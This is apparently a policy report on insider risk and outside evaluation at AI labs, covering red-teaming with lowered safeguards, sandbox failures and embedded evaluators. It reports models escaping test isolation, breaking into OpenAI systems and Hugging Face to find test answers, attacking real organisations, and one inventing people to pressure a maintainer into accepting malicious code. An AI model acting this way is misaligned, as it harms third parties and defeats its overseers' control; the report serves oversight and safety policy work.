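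Deciding how long to keep the data is harder. Deleting it quickly protects privacy, but Google found Linwei Ding's first uploads only after about 19 months. A 90-day limit would have erased most of the evidence. The company could keep records of who read weights, and how much data each person exported, for several years. The content of messages and prompts reveals far more about people's private opinions, so the company could delete it after a few months unless investigators needed it.

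The rules should say what an alert can lead to. Under a rule modelled on the National Research Council's advice on polygraphs, an alert alone could justify a check or a question but not a dismissal. If the check finds an unauthorised transfer, the company should still suspend access at once.

### Whether colleagues speak up

Staff are more likely to report a colleague if they expect a measured response. The Air Force case is the clearest evidence, because people in the unit withheld what they knew for fear of an overreaction. The case covers only that unit and its view of security officials, so it is weak evidence of how software affects trust. Monitoring could still create the same fear if employees see colleagues lose access for weeks over a false alarm.

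The National Research Council's warning about overconfidence also suggests that staff may stop watching for themselves if they believe software detects everything. Yet it was people who noticed Teixeira's note-taking, Laatsch's offer and the recorder in OpenAI's conference room. These cases may exaggerate how much better people are, since thefts that software stops early seldom make the news. Still, somebody at the next desk might have seen Laatsch's notepad, which no software on his computer could have detected.

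A company doesn't need every concern to reach its security team. If each of the four Teixeira incidents had had a 50 percent chance of being fully reported, the chance of at least one full report would have been 94 percent. With a 25 percent chance for each, it would still have been 68 percent.

To get more reports, a company can give staff a single place to send them, so nobody has to work out whether telling a supervisor is enough. It should usually respond to a minor concern first with a conversation and a look at the logs, and leave the person's access in place unless the logs show something worse. The security team could also publish how many reports it received each year and how many it closed after a conversation. If most ended that way, staff would have more reason to believe that reporting a colleague won't ruin an innocent person's career.

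Security training needs to cover realistic cases. In the Air Force inspectors' group sessions with 199 people from Teixeira's wing, 80 percent thought their security training was ineffective. They had received it on an annual training day crowded with other compulsory subjects. They wanted group discussions instead, and many also asked for practical exercises. An interpretability team could spend an hour discussing what each person would do if a colleague kept opening another project's checkpoints and said it was for a side experiment.

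## Red-team work on models with their safeguards lowered

Red-teamers look like attackers to monitoring software, and many of them also work on versions of a model that would be useful to an attacker because they give help that the company refuses to its customers. Anyone with access to these versions can get that help just by typing questions, so most employees should not have access.

Red teams need versions of a model with lowered safeguards because refusals hide what the model can do. Suppose a model can answer a fraction *c* of a set of dangerous questions but refuses a fraction *r* of the set. If each refusal scores zero and the model refuses easy and hard questions equally often, its score is *c*(1 − *r*). A model that refuses nothing and can answer 40 percent of the questions would score 40 percent, and so would one that can answer 80 percent but refuses half. The second model is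 far more dangerous once somebody finds a way around its refusals.

### Versions of a model and their uses

A released model usually has two kinds of safeguard, classifiers and refusals. Classifiers are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block forbidden material. The company can switch them off for a single tester. Refusals come from the model's training, so removing them means training a different version. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, even a harmful one.

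| Version | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| As released | Whether the safeguards hold | Abilities the safeguards hide |
| Filters off, refusals kept | How the model behaves when only its training restrains it | Abilities behind the refusals |
| Helpful-only | What someone could do after getting past every safeguard | How hard it is to get past them |
| Fine-tuned for harm | The worst that someone with the weights could make of it | What ordinary users could do |

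OpenAI has let testers of biological and cyber risks use models with and without safeguards. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and judged how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned a version to be harmful to see how dangerous others could make it. Few outside organisations have the equipment to repeat that work, so OpenAI instead asked outside experts to review its methods and results, and changed the fine-tuning process in response. Reviewers can therefore improve such a test without using the dangerous version.

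### SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, tested two unreleased checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. The biological filter was off, but the checkpoints still had their refusal training.

This version worked well for tests of knowledge. The newer checkpoint scored 52 percent on 322 questions about practical virology, refused none of them, and beat every human expert who had taken the test. On three other knowledge tests, it refused at most 4.9 percent of the questions.

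Refusals can distort the results of such a test. Claude Opus 4, an older model, refused more than 90 percent of the questions on dangerous human pathogens, yet it outscored the GPT-5.5 checkpoint on the rest. SecureBio corrects for refusals by leaving out the questions a model refuses. If a model refuses harder questions more often, this correction overstates its ability.

The checkpoint was poorly suited to some of the agentic tests. In one set of nine tasks with biological design software, it refused often on most of them. Sometimes it refused and then gave a partly or fully correct answer anyway. In one task, every run contained a refusal, but some still earned points. Leaving out runs with refusals therefore discarded evidence of ability, and SecureBio found it difficult to conclude much from the few that remained.

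Three specialists also questioned the checkpoints for about 22 hours. Refusals made it hard for two of them to find the limits of the models' knowledge in their own fields. Innocent-sounding requests sometimes weakened the refusals, but SecureBio did not systematically test how well the refusals would hold up against a determined user.

A helpful-only version of the model would have suited the agent tasks better. Evaluators could find out on the first morning that a version doesn't suit a test by running ten samples of each test, so an access agreement should let them switch versions during the week.

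### Tests that reached real systems

The dangerous product of a biology test is usually text, but in a cybersecurity test the model runs commands. A company that lowers safeguards for a cybersecurity test therefore relies much more on the test environment to contain the model. That containment failed in 2026 at OpenAI and at two outside testers.

In July, OpenAI tested models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks about exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual filters. The test environment let the models install software packages but was meant to keep them off the internet. The models got past the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers.

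*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never meant to release. Ninety-three percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and withdrawn it from research access.

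OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of models in much of its training and internal coding, but not in these evaluations. It found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. A red team has to remove a model's refusals to measure what the model can do, but it can keep the monitor running.

At Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, a misconfiguration left an internet connection open. Anthropic had told its models in their prompts that they had no internet access, and the models attacked real organisations, mostly believing the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 runs. The models had no filters but kept their safety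 training. One stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, that the first search missed. An OpenAI model at Irregular also attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target's.

Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of transcripts after its evaluations. A random 1 percent sample of those 141,006 runs would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of the six, so every run should be monitored for events this rare.

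The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert and found no resulting harm.

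Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of 43 for Mythos 5 and one out of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts and credentials that others had left behind, so these rates don't reliably show how the models compare.

### The rules that followed

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of its outside testing, but no finished rules. The review covers how to identify high-risk tests, agree on their scope, decide on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, handle credentials, and stop a run. Three weeks later, OpenAI said it now required monitoring of written reasoning in all evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

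Reuters reported that Anthropic had paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks". On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the tests had resumed under new practices. Anthropic follows these practices itself and has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them.

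In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, some involving US government sites, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could be confident of controlling its agents, according to Europa Press's *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

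| Rule | Risk it addresses | Tests it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: review of scope, internet access and lowered safeguards | Company and tester misunderstand what the set-up allows | Those that need unusual access at short notice |
| OpenAI, August: monitoring of written reasoning | Nobody notices misconduct for days | Those whose questions an evaluator wants to keep private |
| Anthropic, August: sealed sandbox, checked before each evaluation, with no internet by default | A model reaches real systems | Attacks that depend on live services |
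| Anthropic, August: tasks must be solvable | A model that is stuck looks for other targets | Searches for flaws that nobody has found |
| Anthropic, August: prompts state what is off limits | A model mistakes real systems for part of the test | Whether a model respects limits that nobody has stated |
| Anthropic, August: a live monitor ends runs that leave their scope | Harm continues until somebody reads the log | Long runs, if false alarms are common |
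| Anthropic, October: no live internet in internal evaluations | Unwanted actions on real websites | Browsing the live web, which becomes impossible |

Requiring tasks to be solvable could exclude some of the most informative tests. An evaluator can usually meet this requirement by writing a solution and keeping it from the model. But nobody can write a solution in advance for a flaw that is still unknown, and a model finding such flaws would be an early sign of a new and dangerous ability.

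False alarms could also distort results. Suppose a model would succeed in 30 of 100 runs, but the monitor wrongly stops ten runs, including six that would have succeeded, because inventive attacks look the most suspicious. The evaluator then sees 24 successes, which is 24 percent of all runs or about 27 percent of the 90 that finished. Evaluators should report how many runs the monitor stopped and have someone read those transcripts.

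The monitoring rule may give some evaluators more access than they had. Anthropic wants them to monitor the model's thinking as well as its actions, which they can do only if the company shows them that thinking.

Anthropic's October suspension of live website tests has a greater downside. Recorded copies of websites can replace some of these tests, but a copy may not respond properly to an action its makers didn't expect, so Anthropic may learn how a model behaves on real sites only after the model has left testing.

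### Safe practice or narrower scrutiny

Paid security testers normally agree with the client beforehand which systems they may attack. The organisations that the models broke into had made no such agreement, and the first two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. On this view, the new rules are ordinary precautions that should already have been in place. AISI, which has no model to sell, drew similar lessons from its own incident. It now requires a justification for internet access, and it is introducing live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. Anthropic's practices also do not restore the safeguards that testers need removed.

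The opposing view is that companies now have more control over the tests that could embarrass them. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* points out that outside evaluators work under contract to the companies they assess, and that those companies generally set the conditions. No independent regulator checks whether the test environment is safe, and Anthropic decided for itself when testing could resume. A pause of several weeks is longer than SecureBio's entire assessment, so another pause at the wrong time could leave a model without outside cyber tests before its release.

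AISI's discovery supports this objection. Its agents could not have tried to deceive a real maintainer without an internet connection. A simulation might have revealed the same tendency, but the result would have been less convincing because models often recognise tests. Still, evaluators shouldn't gather such evidence from strangers. They could set up a real project on the public internet and recruit willing maintainers.

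The precautions seem reasonable, but the company's freedom to refuse an exception is harder to justify. Anthropic will allow internet access only where it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope, and no third party decides whether a test meets that standard. A company could publish its criteria, answer requests within a few days, and let evaluators report which tests it refused.

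### Who, how long, where and with what network

Outside testers don't need a copy of the weights for most of this work, because they can query a version that the company hosts. The company should give access to named people and lower only the safeguards relevant to their test. For example, a biologist can work with the biological filter off and the cyber filter on. A helpful-only model doesn't refuse requests in any field, but the company can still apply filters for the fields that aren't being tested.

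A company also needs to limit what its own staff can do. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new rules require. OpenAI restricted access to its research model, which removes more risk but means that researchers need special permission to study why the model behaved as it did.

Time limits matter less for a hosted model than for a copy, which the company can't recall. A tester with a week may have to spend two days checking the sandbox and trying out the tasks, which leaves five for the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues proposed at least 20 working days of access. That much time adds little risk if the company logs every query and closes the account automatically at the end.

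Isolation can fail on the evaluator's machines or the company's. At Irregular, neither company knew that the connection was open. At OpenAI, the models had enough access to the company's research systems to break into them. It is safer to run the tests on separate machines that the evaluator controls, that the company can inspect beforehand, and that have no route to the weights or to customers' data. A company that runs the tests on its own machines, perhaps with an embedded evaluator, should isolate those machines just as strictly.

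The network should be closed unless the test requires a connection. Evaluators can install most tools beforehand. If a test needs a few outside services, evaluators can allow connections to those alone, with their owners' agreement. They should reserve full internet access for questions they can't answer any other way, and have a person watch those runs.

Both the evaluator and the company should be able to stop a run immediately, and a monitor should stop it automatically when an agent leaves its scope. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that is already on the internet can do a lot in 30 minutes, so the monitor should pause the run before staff investigate.

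Restarting a test needs different rules from stopping one, because a company that can stop a test indefinitely can also suppress an unwelcome result. The company should record the reason for each stop, let the test resume once the fault is fixed, and extend the evaluator's access by the time lost.

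## Giving outside evaluators employee-like access

A tester who queries a hosted model sees only what the company has chosen to host. An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works inside the company, with access like an employee's. This arrangement deliberately makes the evaluator an insider. Companies expect most insiders to be loyal, but an embedded evaluator is useful only if they are willing to publish information the company would rather keep private.

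All the controls described so far apply to evaluators too, and each gives the company some power over the people examining it. The company can reject evaluators during vetting, withhold documents under need-to-know rules, and may be able to infer from activity logs what an evaluator has begun to suspect. An agreement therefore has to specify how far the company may use these powers.

### From the September pledges to the first agreements

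Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught failures like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only employees use it, for instance by corrupting its successor's training. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every deployment, and evaluators cannot check those by prompting a model.

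In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals, and compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage before attacking it. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators.

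Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). As described there, the accord commits companies to less than the two chief executives promised, because a company can work with an outside evaluator without giving it employee-like access.

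Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that an Accenture team will test models and their safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

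### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Their access to internal tools is similar to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams.

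The comparison with Anthropic's own risk assessors sets both a minimum and a limit for the access METR can expect. Those assessors have no obvious need to copy the weights or read customers' conversations, so METR can't assume it will be allowed to do either. But METR can object if the assessors relied on a document that it hasn't seen.

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators read that material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators who are expert in testing frontier models and hold no equity in the company they assess.

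METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information that falls into categories set beforehand, but Anthropic itself decides whether a passage belongs to one of them.

METR had already been working with internal records for two months when Anthropic made the announcement. From 12 August to 29 October it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and could question the researchers who understood them. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR got more than it had expected. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than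 one limited to fixed categories.

### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four partners gets access based on what its assessment needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the list OpenAI draws from: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and discussions with the staff responsible.

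Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them. Apollo will test four claims it earlier said developers should be able to make: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, with relevant training data, evaluation results, records of changes to training, and behaviour its monitors flagged. Apollo will also get tools and computing for its own experiments, and will publish two reports.

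OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

A separate rule bars Apollo from publishing a claim on an employee's word alone. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two days during training, Apollo can look for a gap in the monitoring records and report what it finds, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, which is a formal confirmation of the statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, and a published refusal does the company some harm. But if no records exist and OpenAI declines, readers may learn only that OpenAI wouldn't confirm something, even if it was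 the most important thing the evaluator heard.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, will place researchers at OpenAI and use its own software to analyse model internals. The work covers monitoring and debugging training runs as well as alignment. This matters because Charnock and colleagues, who proposed the access levels AL1 to AL3, had found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model. However, the results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the collaboration progresses. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

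METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample outputs from checkpoints and read transcripts and monitoring records from the run. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed that METR will assess OpenAI's monitors.

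Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score in training without doing the intended task). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually full terms. Transluce staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read the models' raw written reasoning. The staff can also read selected evaluations, many past transcripts, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe enough. OpenAI provides devices, computing power and a workspace but does not pay Transluce.

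OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides on requests for further access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes to the committee or raise concerns with it directly.

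| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, similar to the company's own risk-assessment staff | Materials chosen for each assessment, with requests for more |
| Equipment | Company devices in the company's offices | Company devices on site, though Transluce may also use some of its own tools |
| Duration | Ongoing, under the September pledge | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
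| Publication | METR publishes, with redactions in fixed categories | Apollo and Transluce publish after OpenAI has requested redactions. Transluce publishes nothing on internal-only models |
| Veto | None over findings, but Anthropic decides what fits a redaction category | None over Apollo's unfavourable findings as such, but Apollo can't publish what employees say without attestation or independent evidence |

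The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most troubling of these terms. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model during its pilot, it could tell the board's committee but not the public.

### What evaluators and regulators have asked for

Shortly after the pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It has five conditions:

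1. **Independence.** AI companies don't own or govern the evaluator, do no other significant business with it, and don't make payment depend on its findings.
2. **Several viewpoints.** Each company embeds more than one organisation and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms, and can speak to the board without a filter. A company may redact only through a time-limited process, to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
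4. **Protection from retaliation.** An unwelcome finding doesn't lead to a lawsuit or the loss of funding.
5. **Access.** Evaluators get the systems, data, tools and rooms that senior staff doing comparable risk assessments can use, and can talk to relevant employees one to one. Sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties is the exception.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to meeting the fifth condition, but OpenAI's scheme does not. Goodfire's and Accenture's roles don't fit the first condition well, because both look partly like business partnerships. The Forum also points to a standard set of terms called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its pilot.

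Apollo's own principle is access equivalent to an employee's, with the company having to justify any exception.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, AAL-4, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. A six-week review in which the company decides every request for more access belongs near the bottom. METR's longer stay at Anthropic could rank higher, but it can't reach AAL-4 while METR relies on Anthropic for the records it checks.

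The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for both insider security and evaluator access at companies that sign it. A company must state which attackers its defences should stop, and these must include insiders. The security measures include background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change the weights of unreleased models, and hardened interfaces so that fewer people have direct access. The Code also treats models that might copy themselves out or commit sabotage as an insider threat.

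The Code calls for independent outside evaluators to test models that could pose systemic risks, with exceptions such as a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed. Companies must give evaluators suitable access, which may include activations, gradients and versions with few safeguards, and must guard against the resulting security risks. The Code doesn't require companies to embed evaluators, and it lets them decide how much access is enough, so a company could cite the security measures as a reason for giving very little.

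### Whether OpenAI has kept its pledge

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce, one of OpenAI's four partners, says its access is not comparable. The strongest complaints in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) are about communication with employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that evaluators need to interview employees, who can tell them what they have missed.

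OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most. OpenAI also says the scheme fulfills the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He welcomes the scheme and its choice of partners, but concludes that it does not meet the pledge.

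He is right about the pledge, but scoped access is a reasonable way to treat an insider. It is largely consistent with the principle of least privilege, and sharing Slack messages from every team would expose know-how that OpenAI hides from many of its own staff. Employees at a company with secret projects don't all have the same access, so "employee-like" means little until the company specifies which employees' access it is offering.

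A fixed scope is a problem because evaluators are looking for things nobody has thought to list. Need-to-know rules caused the same problem for intelligence analysts before the attacks of 11 September 2001. OpenAI could give each team the message channels of the people who built and monitored the training run under review, plus a searchable index of other documents. Evaluators would then know what to request, and Transluce's practice of publishing refusals would show how often OpenAI said no. The list of approved employees is harder to defend, because a company can keep a security log of who met whom without joining the conversation.

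### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results of this access useful. At a conference in October, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, gave some reasons they might not be useful, EconoTimes reported. Reviewers need expertise in the system they assess, and readers can't compare results when every evaluator uses a different method. Reproducing a test may require the model's weights. An evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the surrounding software, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

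METR's work at Anthropic shows how much uncertainty can remain after months of access. Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. But METR said that 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised it. Across that range, a year of progress at the old rate would take anywhere from about nine months to four.

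The uncertainty came largely from the question itself. According to Brinsa, METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, but different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a person who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run.

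Access let METR check Anthropic's public wording against private figures that nobody outside could have seen, though it didn't settle how fast research was going. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

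### Conclusions without their grounds

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR still said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

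Members of the British parliament had the same problem. On 27 November, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. A week later, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that withholding the material made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

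Anthropic's reason is credible, because a rival would want evidence about what makes AI research faster. But the same reason would apply to almost any evidence on the subject, so fixed categories offer little protection when the question under study is itself a trade secret. The Forum's conditions might not have changed the result either, since they allow redactions that protect critical intellectual-property interests.

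A company could keep the evidence from rivals and still let someone check it. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality rules, could read the redacted passages and publish a sentence on whether they support the conclusion. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the security of its models, could do the same. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce includes a weaker version of this check, because the committee that receives the full report belongs to the foundation's own board. Redactions could also expire. A training metric from October 2026 will be much less useful to a competitor after a year or two, but readers could still use it to check whether METR had interpreted it correctly.

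When readers can't see the evidence, they have to decide whether to trust the evaluator. Gyges argues that they shouldn't trust METR, which he considers too close to Anthropic, too small, and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw at any time. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He says an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

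METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR does not accept payment for its assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. At Anthropic, METR also kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, some of which were awkward for the company. METR therefore seems more independent in its day-to-day work than Gyges allows. His point about authority is stronger, because METR stays only as long as Anthropic consents, whereas a bank can't make its supervisor leave. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

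### Each organisation is another way in

Embedding several organisations makes it less important whether any one of them is independent enough, but each addition gives attackers another target. If we assume that each organisation has a 3 percent chance a year of a breach that exposes the company's secrets, four would have about an 11 percent chance a year of at least one. Attackers do target evaluators. In a security update on 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed that someone had stolen a key to publicly available models in March and used up a large amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by accident. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it called both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

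METR is also now a shared point of failure, because it works inside two rival companies. Someone who recruited the right person there, or broke into its systems, might learn about both. METR's main defence is to compartmentalise information internally. In a February description of its practices, METR (2026) lists six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which company made the model. Only the researchers evaluating a model can generate or read its outputs, and they work on a separate, secret copy of the analysis code.

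The same policy covers leaks that software would not detect. For example, a meeting's title may appear on the display outside a room. Staff can also reveal information by betting on a public prediction market, or by confirming that they don't have access to a model. If an evaluator denies testing models from three companies and declines to comment on a fourth, the listener can infer that it has tested the fourth company's models. New staff practise with mock questioning, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses to learn from them.

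METR also uses background checks, logins that require a security key, a list of approved programs for its computers, and automatic alerts for unusual access. These measures helped it earn a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which outside auditors check the design of security controls at one point in time. A Type II audit, which checks whether the controls worked over several months, would give an AI company more information.

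Having evaluators work on company equipment removes much of the remaining risk. If METR's six employees read Anthropic's records only on Anthropic's machines, a breach of METR's own network would expose their notes and drafts but not the records. The evaluators lose some privacy, since the company's security staff could see logs of which files they open. The agreement should let only a small security group read those logs, and only to investigate a suspected breach. In Goodfire's arrangement, OpenAI also has to trust the software Goodfire runs near its models, so it should review that code as strictly as it would an employee's.

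Device policies cannot stop evaluators from remembering what they read. Someone who has studied a company's largest training run could take a job at a rival the following month. An evaluator who hopes to work for the company itself could also write a gentler report. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which can reduce both risks if the period is long enough for the evaluator's knowledge to become outdated. A long cooling-off period also makes the work less attractive to the few people qualified to do it, so evaluators will probably need to be paid during that time by someone other than the company they assessed.

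## Deciding what researchers may share outside

Employees who work with outside evaluators need separate rules on what they may share and with whom, because access controls only determine which files they can open. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers deny breaking any rules.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October. Korbak worked on keeping models' written reasoning useful to monitors, and was METR's technical contact while it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni worked on the same investigation and on commitments between AI companies to keep their models monitorable. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

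OpenAI said its investigation confirmed that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later, it described a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

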